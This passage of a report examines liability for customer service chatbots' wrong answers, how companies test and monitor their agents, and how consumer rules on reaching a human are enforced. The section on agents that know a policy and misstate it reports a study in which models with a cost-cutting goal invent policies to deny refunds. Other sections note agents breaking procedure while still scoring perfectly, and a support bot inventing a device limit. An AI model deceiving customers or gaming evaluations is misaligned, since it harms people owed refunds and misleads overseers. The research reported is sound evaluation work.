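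That test becomes harder to apply when the customer also uses software. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that two automated systems had made on a cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer of the profiting system knew or expected when he wrote it, and upheld the trades because he had not been trying to exploit a mistake. If a customer's AI agent accepts a mistaken offer from a shop's chatbot, a court following *Quoine* would look at what the customer knew when she set up the agent, and might uphold a bargain that she would have recognised as a mistake if she had seen the price.

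### Deceptive practices

Consumer law on deception is often easier to use than negligence, because the customer does not have to prove that the company was careless. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about UPC, a Hungarian cable company that had told a subscriber the wrong end date for a period he had already paid for. He timed his cancellation accordingly and ended up paying two providers for the same few days, which cost him less than €20. The Court held that a mistake affecting a single consumer could be a misleading commercial practice, even though UPC had acted unintentionally and the subscriber could have found the right date himself.

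A person made UPC's mistake, but the ruling does not depend on that. Under the ruling, Air Canada's argument that Moffatt could have read the other page would fail. Evidence of careful testing is also much less useful as a defence, since a company's good intentions do not make its statement true.

Consumer protection laws in the United States vary by state. New York State lets someone injured by a deceptive practice sue for their actual loss or $50, whichever is greater. Only the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can enforce New York City's own consumer law, according to Protect Borrowers' *Holding Corporations Accountable by Empowering Everyday New Yorkers* (2026). The group wants the city to let residents enforce it themselves. New Yorkers can therefore sue under state law over outright falsehoods, but that law may not help someone whose complaint is that a chatbot was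 useless.

### The new EU directive on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will not help a customer who has lost only money. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. Someone harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. But the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Its preamble states that purely financial loss is not enough by itself, so the directive does not cover Moffatt's lost discount, a missed refund or an unnecessary bank fee.

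The directive could matter if a pharmacy's chatbot gave a customer the wrong dose of a medicine and she became ill. Even then, the pharmacy's supplier might argue that the problem was bad information and not a defective product. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected a claim under the old directive by an Austrian newspaper reader who had followed a printed tip. The tip said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The Court ruled that wrong advice alone did not make the newspaper a defective product.

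The comparison with a newspaper is less convincing for a chatbot, because the software is meant to give answers and the fault lies in how it produces them. The new directive covers software, which makes that argument easier to make, but courts have not yet ruled on it.

A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for people to get evidence about AI systems and to prove that a company's fault had caused their loss. The Commission abandoned it in 2025. Customers with purely financial losses therefore still depend mainly on contract law, consumer law and each member state's rules on negligence.

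### Dividing the cost with the software supplier

A customer can normally claim against the company she dealt with, even if another business supplied the chatbot. She has no contract with the supplier and may not know its name. If the company pays her, it can then try to recover the money from the supplier. Whether it succeeds depends mostly on what the two businesses agreed.

Suppose a retailer pays a supplier $120,000 a year for a chatbot. The retailer changes its returns policy, and the chatbot then gives 2,000 customers the wrong deadline. Each loses $150, for a total of $300,000.

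| Why the chatbot gave the wrong deadline | Who would probably bear the cost |
|---|---|
| The retailer never uploaded the new policy | The retailer |
| The supplier's software failed to load the new policy | The supplier, if the contract promises that updates will work |
| The model misstated the correct policy | The retailer, unless the supplier promised a level of accuracy |
| The supplier switched to a worse model without notice | The supplier, if the contract required notice or testing |

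Even where the supplier is at fault, it may not pay the whole amount. Software contracts commonly limit a supplier's total liability, often to about a year's fees. Under that limit, the retailer would recover at most $120,000 and bear the other $180,000. Many contracts also exclude any promise that the software's answers will be correct. The supplier may agree to cover claims that its product infringes copyright, but that agreement would not cover claims from customers who missed their refunds.

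This division is partly defensible because the retailer knows its own policies, decides which questions the chatbot may answer and can correct a customer's problem directly. But the retailer usually cannot see how the supplier has changed the model or the search software. The contract should assign responsibility for testing each change and provide access to the logs. Without the logs, the two businesses cannot establish which row of the table applies.

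Some suppliers charge companies for each conversation their software resolves, which can also create a bad incentive. If the contract counts a conversation as resolved whenever the customer leaves without asking for a person, the supplier gets paid even when the chatbot gave her a false deadline and she believed it. A better contract would refund the fee if she returned with the same problem.

Insurers have started to sell cover for some of these losses. In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for companies that face claims because an AI tool performed badly. It pays when the tool does worse than the insurers expected from Armilla's initial assessment, so the company may still have to cover losses from mistakes within the expected error rate.

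But most wrong answers never become claims. If one in 50 of the retailer's 2,000 customers demanded compensation, the bill would be $6,000, and the retailer would gain little by arguing with its supplier over it.

### Cursor, a Chinese promise and CarGurus

The best-known wrong answer since *Moffatt* did not lead to a court ruling. In April 2025 users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that the software logged them out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", an AI system, saying that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed. The user posted the answer on Reddit, and other customers said they were cancelling.

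Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised, blamed the logouts on a change meant to improve security and said the company had refunded the user. Cursor also began labelling AI replies to support emails. Most of its customers would have found it difficult to sue. Those who cancelled had stopped paying for the service, and if they found a replacement at a similar price, they would have lost little or no money, probably less than Cursor itself lost.

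In a judgment publicised in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China rejected a man's claim against the company behind a general-purpose chatbot that had given him wrong information about a university's campus. When he challenged the answer, the chatbot replied that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was not. He sued for 9,999 yuan. The court held that the chatbot was not a legal person and that its offer did not express the company's intention. It also held that the wrong answer was not a defective product, so the man had to prove that the company was at fault. The court found no fault because the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them.

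The Hangzhou court and the British Columbia tribunal agreed that a chatbot cannot be responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal held the company responsible instead, while the Chinese court found that the promise bound nobody. The facts explain much of the difference, because the man in Hangzhou was not asking a business about its own prices and an offer of 100,000 yuan was not believable. A Chinese retailer that refused to honor a discount offered by its own sales chatbot could not safely rely on the judgment.

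New York City has sued CarGurus, a website for comparing cars. Kalmowitz (2026), in *CarGurus Sued By New York City For Allegedly Lying About Dealership Prices*, reported on 19 October that the city accused the company of misleading customers about vehicle prices. The city's announcement in Newsroom America also alleges junk fees, false advertising and a "misleading AI chatbot". The announcement mentions no ruling. It also does not describe what the chatbot told anyone, so it is unclear whether the chatbot invented facts or repeated misleading prices from the site.

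That distinction will affect how much the case matters. If the chatbot only repeated the site's prices, the court could decide the whole dispute under ordinary advertising rules. If it gave false answers of its own, the court might have to decide when a changing set of automated replies amounts to a deceptive practice. DCWP can investigate this more easily than a customer could because, as WilmerHale notes, its commissioner can issue subpoenas. It can seek restitution for customers as well as penalties. But the parties could settle without resolving anything about the chatbot.

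In 2023, New York City released a chatbot to help business owners check city rules, and reporters found it was telling businesses to break the law. Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "unusable" and planned to shut it down to save money, according to Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A shop owner who had followed its advice would probably have had no claim against the city. American courts very rarely hold a government to wrong advice from its staff and would have little reason to be stricter about its software.

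### Why so few cases reach a decision

A chatbot's wrong answer usually costs a customer too little to justify a legal claim. Moffatt waited 15 months from the first application to the decision and won $650.88, which a lawyer could have charged for two or three hours' work. The claim was worth bringing only because the tribunal worked online, charged $125 and did not require a lawyer. If the fees had been higher or a hearing compulsory, it might have been more sensible to accept Air Canada's offer of a $200 coupon.

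Customers with small losses can sometimes sue together, but wrong answers from a language model are badly suited to group claims because each customer may have asked a different question and received a different answer, and some will not have believed it. A scripted chatbot makes a group claim easier because it gives everyone the same false statement. Companies with the most unpredictable chatbots may therefore face the least risk from group lawsuits.

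Many American companies also use contract clauses that require customers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator. These clauses often let customers use small-claims courts, but they block most group lawsuits, and arbitrators' decisions are seldom public. They can't explain the shortage of cases in Europe, where consumer law makes it hard to impose arbitration on customers in advance, or in Ontario and Quebec, which restrict such clauses. The small losses involved are a better general explanation.

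Companies also have good reason to pay before a ruling. McMillan advises businesses to consider settling chatbot disputes out of court, because a claim for $812.02 made news around the world. A company that follows this advice will refund the most persistent customers, especially those with screenshots, without the public hearing about it. The decided cases then come mainly from companies that misjudged the risk, so they are poor evidence of what chatbots get wrong or how often customers are compensated.

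Almost nobody can find the decisions in some disputes, because many small-claims courts do not publish written reasons. The British Columbia tribunal that decided *Moffatt* does publish them, which may be part of why the case is famous.

New York City could see more cases if it adopts the POWER Act, which Mamdani and DCWP's commissioner, Samuel Levine, announced in October 2026. The bill would let injured people sue under the city's consumer law without waiting for DCWP to act. It was still pending in mid-November, according to WilmerHale. But a right to sue does little for someone who has lost $40 unless the law also guarantees a minimum award or makes the losing company pay her legal fees.

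## How companies check their automated agents

Few wrong answers lead to a claim, so companies mostly have to find their chatbots' mistakes themselves. Their usual checks catch failures that show up in company records, such as a refund sent to the wrong account. These checks are much worse at finding customers who gave up or believed a false answer, because both kinds of chat look finished.

Companies rarely publish how they check their agents or what they find. NatWest's account of the agent it built to sort fraud and dispute cases is unusually detailed, though the bank's own researchers wrote it.

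### A better score from a hidden button

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company in one day. Its bot passes 300 of them to human agents. Of the other 700, 450 get their problem solved, 150 give up and 100 get a wrong answer. The containment rate, the share of contacts that never reach a person, is 70 percent, but the bot solved the problem in only 45 percent of contacts.

The company then moves the button for a human agent to a page that few customers find, and 100 more people give up.

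| | Button visible | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Bot solves the problem | 450 | 450 |
| Customer gives up | 150 | 250 |
| Bot gives a wrong answer | 100 | 100 |
| Human agent takes the case | 300 | 200 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 80% |
| Share of contacts the bot solves | 45% | 45% |

If human agents solve four in five of the cases they receive, the total number of solved problems falls from 690 to 610. A manager who looks only at containment would think the bot had improved.

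Tracking repeat contacts would not necessarily reveal the effect of hiding the button. Suppose half of the customers who gave up or got a wrong answer come back within a week, and the company counts every other case the bot did not pass to a human as solved. Hiding the button would then raise the bot's apparent resolution rate from 57.5 to 62.5 percent, because many of the people who gave up never return. To find them, the company has to ask customers whether their problem is solved, or check for the result itself, such as a refund that reached the customer's account.

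### Tests before launch

Atreya and colleagues tested NatWest's agent in simulation, had the bank's specialists chat with it over three rounds, and attacked it with hostile prompts. The agent's gain in accuracy over the old phone menu was 30.6 percent in simulation, but only 16 percent when the specialists played the customers. The two tests may have used different cases or earlier versions of the agent, but the gap is a reason to distrust a launch decision based on simulation alone.

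The bank also added filters to the agent. One screens what customers type, and another checks the replies for invented content, which it identified with more than 95 percent accuracy in tests. Even at that accuracy, most of its alarms could be false in daily use. If 100 of 10,000 replies contained something invented, and the filter was right 95 percent of the time on good and bad replies alike, it would catch 95 of the bad ones but also flag 495 good ones. About five in six alarms would then be false, and staff who had to check them all might soon stop reading carefully.

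A test can also count a failure of service as a success. NatWest's filters block messages that are not in English, and the researchers report this as a strength. It probably makes the agent safer, since people can use other languages to get round its rules. But the test also counts it as a success when the filters block a customer reporting a fraud in Polish, who still needs help.

Tests before launch also miss later changes. A bot that passed in March may give customers the wrong return deadline in April if the company shortens its return period and nobody reruns the tests.

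### Limits on what the agent may do

A company can limit its agent by writing a rule into the agent's instructions or, more reliably, by building the rule into the software that carries out the action. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares two invented businesses that researchers use to test service agents. The shop's software contains 32 checks that reject actions its policy forbids. The airline's policy states that the booking system does not check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation, so only the agent can prevent a mistake. The shop's written policy also had gaps, but an agent could not exploit them because the software blocked the action.

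These limits protect the company's money better than the customer's. Software can reject a refund that the policy forbids, but no check runs when the agent refuses a refund that a customer is owed or gives a false deadline, because the agent then takes no action. Of the 100 wrong answers in the example, built-in limits would catch only those where the agent tried to do something forbidden.

Some permitted actions also need extra care because nobody can undo them. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) argues that companies have to decide when an agent should proceed, when it should ask a question, and when it should spend more effort reasoning before an irreversible change. Cancelling the last seat on a full flight belongs in the final group. Such a rule does little good if the agent misunderstands which booking the customer meant.

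### When the agent should hand over

An automated agent should hand a case to a human when its own answer is too likely to be wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a formula for this threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's answer is right, *w* the cost of a wrong answer and *h* the cost of a human agent's time. Answering costs (1 − *p*) × *w* on average and handing over costs *h*, so the agent should hand over whenever *p* is below 1 − *h*/*w*.

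The result depends heavily on whose costs the company counts. Suppose a human agent's time costs $6 and a wrong answer costs the customer $150. If the company counts the customer's loss, the automated agent should answer only when it is at least 96 percent sure. But if the company counts only the money customers claim back, and one in 50 claims it, a wrong answer costs the company $3 on average. That is less than the $6 for a person, so the automated agent would never hand over. Fines and lost customers raise the company's cost, though probably not to $150 for a mistake that most customers never notice.

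The formula also assumes that the agent's estimate of how likely it is to be right is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of the 304 combinations of model and condition. They also differed widely in how likely an answer had to be right before they acted on it. GPT-5-mini tended to act at about 53 percent, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at about 91 percent. A company that swaps one model for another could therefore change how many customers reach a person without changing its written rules.

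None of these tasks was a customer service chat, and newer models may judge themselves better. Still, the remedy the researchers found is cheap enough for companies to try. When they told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as a handover and let it reason for longer, the share of correct decisions rose from 65 to 87 percent. But the model also received an estimate of how accurate a prediction would be, which a bank's bot does not have when a customer asks an unusual question about a mortgage.

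Companies can check afterwards whether a handover took place. *SCOPE* (2026) turns written policies into automated checks, including whether the conversation called for a human agent and whether the automated agent's last reply provided one. Opening a ticket for a specialist counts, but giving the customer a phone number or a link to a help page does not. That is stricter than New York City's draft rule, which would sometimes accept a phone number. But because the second check covers only the last reply, a conversation that ends in a handover would pass even if the customer had to ask six times.

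### Transcripts, automated graders and ratings

Once the agent is live, reviewers usually read a sample of its chats. A small sample is likely to miss rare mistakes. If five of the day's 1,000 customers get the same false refund deadline and reviewers read 20 chats at random, they have about a one in ten chance of seeing any of the five. To recognize the mistake, they must also know the right deadline, since the false answer will be polite and clear. It would be more efficient to sample the chats most likely to contain a failure, such as those that ended just after the bot refused a request or the customer asked for a person.

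A language model can grade every chat instead of a sample. NatWest's automated grader agreed with human experts 79 to 92 percent of the time on matters such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60 percent of the time on empathy and on whether the chat was likely to frustrate the customer. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss would agree 50 percent of the time. An automated grader would therefore be weakest at spotting customers who gave up. It can also miss the bot's mistakes if it relies on the same wrong information. If the company gives both last year's returns policy, the grader will mark outdated answers as correct.

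Customers rate only some of their chats. On Taobao, they rated 17 percent, according to Wang and colleagues. Customers who believe a false answer may rate it highly, and those who close the window in anger may not rate the chat. Ratings are more useful for finding problems that customers can see, such as rude replies or long waits.

### How researchers test customer service agents

The best-known public test is tau-bench (τ-bench), which the software company Sierra released in 2024. A language model plays the customer and follows written instructions about what to ask for. The agent gets a company policy and tools for looking up and changing records. In one task, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles and will accept cancelling and rebooking if a change is impossible. The policy does not allow changes to basic economy tickets but does allow cancellation within 24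 hours of booking. The agent has to check when the ticket was booked, refuse the change, then cancel the ticket and book the new flight.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the agent succeeds only if the company's database ends up exactly as it should and the replies contain any information the customer needed. This is a much better measure than containment because the agent fails if the customer leaves without the right booking. A second version, τ²-bench, added phone support tasks in which the customer also has tools, so the agent has to talk her through the steps.

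*CRMArena-Pro* (2025) covers sales and business-to-business dealings as well as consumer service, and tests whether agents protect confidential information. Its leading agents succeeded about 58 percent of the time when they received the whole request at once and about 35 percent when they had to get the details over several turns. Those scores are from early 2025 and are weak evidence of how current models perform.

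In the more recent *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) corrected tau-bench's scoring, reran the English test on 11 models and built a Japanese version.

| Test | Highest score | When |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, airline | 87.3% | 2026 |
| tau-bench, retail | 88.9% | 2026 |
| tau-bench, phone support | 98.5% | 2026 |
| τ³-Banking | 51.3% | December 2026 |
| CRMArena-Pro, several turns | about 35% | 2025 |

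Claude Fable 5, tested only in Japanese, scored 90.7, 84.5 and 99.4 percent on the first three tests. When tau-bench appeared in 2024, the leading models completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, so agents have become much better at handling ordinary requests. The banking test remains much harder. The top three models on Artificial Analysis' ranking are within a point of one another, so the weakness is not limited to one developer.

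### Why one success is not enough

All the scores in the table are averages, and a company cannot tell from an average whether its agent is reliable. Suppose two bots each handle 100 kinds of request and succeed on 75 percent of attempts. The first always gets 75 kinds right and always fails on the other 25. The second gets every kind right three times in four. If a bot has to succeed four times in a row on the same kind of request, the first still scores 75 percent, but the second scores about 32 percent.

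The company can fix the first bot by sending the 25 kinds of request it gets wrong straight to human agents. It can't do this for the second, because any customer with any request might get a wrong answer. Repeated success therefore matters more than average success to a company that will receive the same request thousands of times. Predictable failures are better than unpredictable ones if the company looks for them before launch, but if it doesn't, they put customers in doom loops.

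Shi and colleagues ran each banking task four times. The best score, 25.5 percent, was for single attempts, and no agent completed more than 13.4 percent of tasks on all four. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, an agent with a 25.5 percent success rate would have succeeded four times in a row on only 0.4 percent of tasks. The agents were therefore somewhat like the first bot, with a core of tasks they could do dependably, but about half of their average score came from tasks they could not reliably repeat. Artificial Analysis does not publish a figure for repeated success, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 51.3 percent reflects dependable work.

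### What the tests get wrong

Yano and colleagues found that about 10 percent of the airline and retail tasks were invalid, so a score near 90 percent may be close to the highest possible. In some of these tasks, the simulated customer had several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent had to guess which one the test counted as correct. On the airline tasks that the researchers repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8 percent before the repairs and 77.8 percent after.

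The original scoring also discarded attempts in which a model kept returning an empty reply. This barely affected the best models, but it raised the airline score of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 28.7 to 93.3 percent. A company that chose this cheap model based on that score would have bought an agent that often failed to reply. In December 2025, Princeton University's HAL leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, removed some results because test answers had leaked into the examples it gave the agent.

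These tests also have a weakness that Yu and colleagues found in simulated bank disputes: an agent can skip a step and still leave a correct final record. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives the example of a τ²-bench customer who suspects that some of her seven flight bookings are mistakes. An agent can get a perfect score on such a case while breaking the procedure it was told to follow.

Simulated customers are another weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how people's behaviour differed from the simulator's on 165 tau-bench tasks, and *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for real ones. A simulated customer has its request written out in advance and no reason to give up after ten minutes, so these tests are badly suited to predicting how many people will abandon a chat. Abandoned chats were the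 largest group of failures in the example.

Language also affects the results. On the retail tasks that needed no repair, Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.8 percent in English and 71.3 percent in Japanese. Part of the gap probably came from the simulated customer, which followed its instructions less faithfully in Japanese. Still, a company that tests its bot only in English can't tell how well it will work in the other languages it launches in.

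### Agents that know the policy and misstate it

An automated agent can give a customer a false answer even when it is able to give the correct one. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests for this. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund to her card. If it answers correctly, they give it a private business goal that favours refusing, in instructions that never mention lying, and then have it talk to a simulated customer.

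On average, the 18 models made false claims in about 25 percent of cases, but the rate varied widely. GPT-5.5 made none in the scored cases, Claude Opus 4.8 made almost none, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in 52 to 54 percent. In five of the eight kinds of business, the most common lie was an invented policy, such as a rule against refunding opened packages. With the 11 models that lied most often, wary customers caught 72 percent of the lies and trusting customers only 32 percent.

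The customers were simulated and another language model judged the conversations, so these percentages don't estimate how often real customers hear invented policies. But the business goal was an instruction a retailer might write without much thought, such as to keep costs down. The company will usually be liable if the bot then gives customers false information, even though the manager who added the instruction didn't ask for that.

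The experiment also suggests a control. After a chat in which the bot refuses a request, the company can give the same case to a model with no business goal in its instructions and ask what the customer is owed. If the two answers conflict, a person should read the chat. This could cover every refusal, including those that customers accepted. It would still miss cases where the company's policy is unclear or both models misunderstand it.

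### From tests to real customers

Performance with real customers is harder to judge. The leading models complete nearly nine in ten retail tasks on tau-bench, but on Taobao in August 2024, human workers took over from Alibaba's agent in 65 percent of the chats that the company had selected as standard enough for it to handle. Much of that gap is due to the age of Alibaba's system. Some of it is due to caution, since a worker or the monitoring software could remove the agent from a chat before it had failed.

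The two also measure different things. A tau-bench task ends when the record is correct. On Taobao, 43 percent of all chats led to another contact about the same problem within seven days, and human agents handled the great majority of those chats. Some of these customers presumably had a correct record but still hadn't received their parcel. A bot that scores 90 percent on a test will probably solve less than 90 percent of a company's customer problems, though its human agents may also fall short of that rate.

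#### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a company that automated too much and changed its mind. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, or 2.3 million conversations. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality (Fortune, 2025).

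The reversal was much smaller than that admission suggests. Klarna promised that customers would always be able to reach a person and began a trial in which remote workers log in when they want to, "in an Uber-type of setup", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Siemiatkowski hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna hires through outside firms, so the plan was largely to exchange one group of human agents for another. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was still "AI-first" and was not replacing employees who left. Siemiatkowski later said the change did not mean mass rehiring, according to ITPro.

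CX Dive reports that the bot still handled two-thirds of inquiries after the announcement. By early 2026, Klarna said the bot was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

It is unclear how Klarna discovered the drop in quality. The company reported a 25 percent fall in repeat issues since the bot's launch, which would normally suggest that quality had risen. Repeat issues could fall while quality dropped if customers with hard problems gave up, or if the bot did well on easy questions while the remaining human service got worse. Klarna has an interest in reporting fewer repeat issues, which promotes its technology, and in promising customers a person, which promotes its brand. Siemiatkowski's explanation, that the company had given cost too much weight, is at least consistent with the hidden-button example.

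#### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of a new voice bot on its inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’* (2025) reports that calls rose. The union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports that managers offered overtime and put team leaders on the phones.

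The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the decision. It told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the workers and let them stay, move within the bank or leave with a payout.

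The bank admitted a mistake about staffing, but it did not say that the bot had given wrong answers or trapped anyone. A rise in calls does not prove that the bot failed, because other causes could add 3,000 calls a week while the bot saves 2,000. The bot may also have added some calls itself. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* describes an earlier field experiment in which customers complained more and asked for people more often when voice software failed to recognise their speech. To tell these explanations apart, the bank would have had to introduce the bot for only some callers and compare them with the rest before deciding on jobs.

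The staff answering the phones noticed the problem, as they could see the queue growing while management was still estimating how many calls it would save. A company that asks its human agents each week which cases the bot keeps sending them, and in what state those cases arrive, would get the same warning earlier and without a tribunal case.

The affected jobs were fewer than 2 percent of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact centre staff, and the reversal did not slow its automation for long. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that by July 2026 a new system was handling more than two million conversations a month. The bank says it already resolves more inquiries from start to finish. Outsiders cannot tell whether that is an improvement for customers or a higher containment rate without knowing how the bank defines a resolved inquiry.

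### Whether the human agent can put things right

Every control that ends with a transfer to a person depends on that person having enough time, information and authority. The Taobao experiment provides the best evidence on time and information, although one of its authors works for Alibaba.

Workers there handled about three chats at once and took around 20 seconds to reply after taking over from the software. Their pay depended on the number of chats. On standard cases they earned the same whether they handled the chat or let the software finish it, so stepping in early meant more work for the same money. When workers did step in early, customers came back about the same problem slightly less often than customers served by people from the start, though the difference could be due to chance.

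Automation also gave the workers more time for other customers. Those who supervised the agent switched away less often from the difficult chats they handled alone, finished them 1.8 percent faster and got ratings 0.09 points higher on a five-point scale. The gains were small, but they went to customers with harder problems. Alibaba did not cut the number of workers in the experiment. Commonwealth Bank planned to cut staff because of the savings it expected from its bot, but had to pay overtime instead.

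Workers on Taobao could watch a chat on screen before taking it over, so missing information was less of a problem than it would be at most companies. But seeing the full conversation was not enough to rescue chats with customers who were already angry.

Authority is the least studied of the three. Taobao's workers followed decision trees with set replies and recommended actions. Wang and colleagues measured how much the workers wrote and how often they offered a solution, but not whether they could grant a refund that the software had refused. Accounts from customers of Bilt and the student loan servicers suggest that many human agents cannot correct the problems they find, but complaints come mostly from people the agents failed to help.

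A company could measure this cheaply by counting how often the first human agent settles a transferred case without passing it on. It could also send human agents test customers whom the bot has wrongly refused a refund, and check whether the agents pay them.

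## Whether public authorities enforce the rules

No authority has yet punished a company under the new customer service rules, because companies in Spain and California do not have to comply until the turn of the year and New York City's rule is still a draft. Whether the new rules make much difference will depend on enforcement. An authority has to learn that a company is keeping customers from human agents, prove it, and be willing to bring a case. The penalty must exceed what the company saved, and somebody has to check afterwards that customers can get through. Companies in the United States have faced some large penalties under older laws for dead-end customer service, but federal supervision has shrunk since 2025.

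### Penalties and how to count violations

| | California | New York City (proposed) | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | Public prosecutors | DCWP | Mostly regional consumer authorities |
| Fines | Up to $5,000 for the first violation, $10,000 for each later one | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 for the third and each later one | €150 to €10,000 for minor breaches, up to €100,000 for serious ones, more if the company profited more |
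| Must companies measure their service? | No | Yes, at least yearly | Yes, with a yearly outside audit |

AB 1609 does not define what counts as one violation. It could be each refused customer, each day without a working route to a human agent, or a company's whole policy. The duty to make a good faith effort applies to "a customer who requests" an agent, which favours counting each refused customer as a violation. But a company shows good faith through its general standards, so a court might treat one bad staffing plan as one violation. An analysis of the bill's spring version, published by the California Legislature, describes the penalty as up to $10,000 per violation but does not define this either.

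The March draft punished only a "pattern or practice" of violations. Legislators removed those words in April, so a prosecutor no longer has to show that a company failed customers repeatedly. They also replaced a reference to the Attorney General and district attorneys with "public prosecutor", which probably lets city attorneys bring cases too.

California courts have counted violations broadly under the state's older consumer laws. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations, half the statutory maximum of $2,500. A court that counts every refused customer as a violation of AB 1609 may likewise set the penalty for each one well below $10,000.

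Spain's law relies on the country's general consumer code, which lets authorities exceed the normal fine and charge a multiple of the company's illegal profit. The multiple is two to four for a minor breach and higher for more serious ones. In 2024 the consumer ministry used the code to fine five low-cost airlines a total of €179 million over practices such as charging for hand luggage, and the airlines appealed. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a business up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first.

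### When refusing a customer stops paying

Suppose a company saves $5 each time it keeps a customer from reaching a human agent. If every refused request counts as a violation, a $10,000 penalty outweighs the saving once authorities punish more than one refusal in 2,000. At New York City's top rate of $3,500, the threshold is one in 700. Because these thresholds are low, both sets of fines look severe if violations are counted this way.

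The counting method completely changes the result. If the company refuses 100,000 requests in a year, it saves $500,000. The table shows the most it could pay if it has no earlier violations and an authority brings a case.

| What counts as one violation | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| The whole policy | $5,000 | $525 |
| Each refusal proved by a complaint, with 100 complaints | $995,000 | $344,575 |
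| Each day of the year | $3,645,000 | $1,272,075 |
| Each refused request | About $1 billion | About $350 million |

If the whole policy counts as one violation, the company keeps nearly all of its saving. At the other extreme, a judge is unlikely to impose a billion-dollar penalty for a practice that saved half a million, and constitutional limits on excessive fines would give the company strong grounds for appeal. The realistic outcomes lie between these extremes and depend mostly on how many refusals an authority can prove. California would need to prove 51 to take away the $500,000 saving, and New York City would need to prove 145.

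These figures also assume that the company is certain to face a case. If only one such company in ten does, the authority must prove about 500 refusals in California, or 1,430 in New York City, for the average penalty to match the saving. Spain's fines, which are set as a multiple of profit, require much less evidence about individual customers but a greater chance of being caught. A fine of four times the profit deters a company only if it thinks its chance of being caught is more than one in four.

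The calculation leaves out several costs that should make companies more careful. A company under investigation pays lawyers, loses some customers and may have to rebuild its phone system under an authority's supervision. In New York City it would also have to repay the people it harmed, which could cost far more than the fines if its chatbot had blocked refunds. The calculation also leaves out factors that favour the company. It earns the saving now and pays the penalty years later, it can usually settle for less than the maximum, and the manager who gets a bonus for cutting costs may have left by then. The $5 figure is also an assumption, since a refused customer who calls back three times may cost the company more than one who reaches a human agent at once.

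### Finding a breach and proving it

Complaints to authorities are probably a better guide to whether customers can reach a person than to whether automated answers are accurate, because customers know when they can't reach a person but may not notice a wrong answer. To report a breach, however, they also have to know that a rule exists and where to complain.

New York City's click-to-cancel rule, which requires businesses to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up, is a useful model. The city's page on the rule, *Click to Cancel*, links to a complaint form for that problem alone. Novak (2026), in *Mamdani’s New Website Lets You Report Businesses That Violate Click-to-Cancel Rule*, reports that fines start at $525, the same as in the customer service draft, and that the mayor's office expects the rule to save New Yorkers up to $162.5 million a year. A similar form for automated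 customer service could record whether the customer asked for a person and how long she waited, which would provide evidence that the CFPB's complaint categories don't capture.

Proof will be harder in California. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said the good faith standard leaves a company with a reasonable plan "insulated from liability". To defeat that defence, a prosecutor needs more than many complaints about 40-minute waits. The prosecutor also needs the company's staffing plans, demand forecasts and perhaps emails in which managers discussed what the delays would save. Prosecutors can demand these documents, but few will do so over a phone queue unless the complaints are numerous or the harm is serious.

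New York City's draft would make the clearest cases easier to prove. If a company offered no way to reach a person, DCWP could rely on the presumption of a breach instead of having to prove that this was unreasonable. Brinsa also points out that under a general provision in the draft, relying on a technology is no defence to a violation of any law DCWP enforces. A company could not avoid a fine by arguing that its supplier's model had behaved unexpectedly. Three city agencies took the same position in a joint statement in September, but the draft would make it binding.

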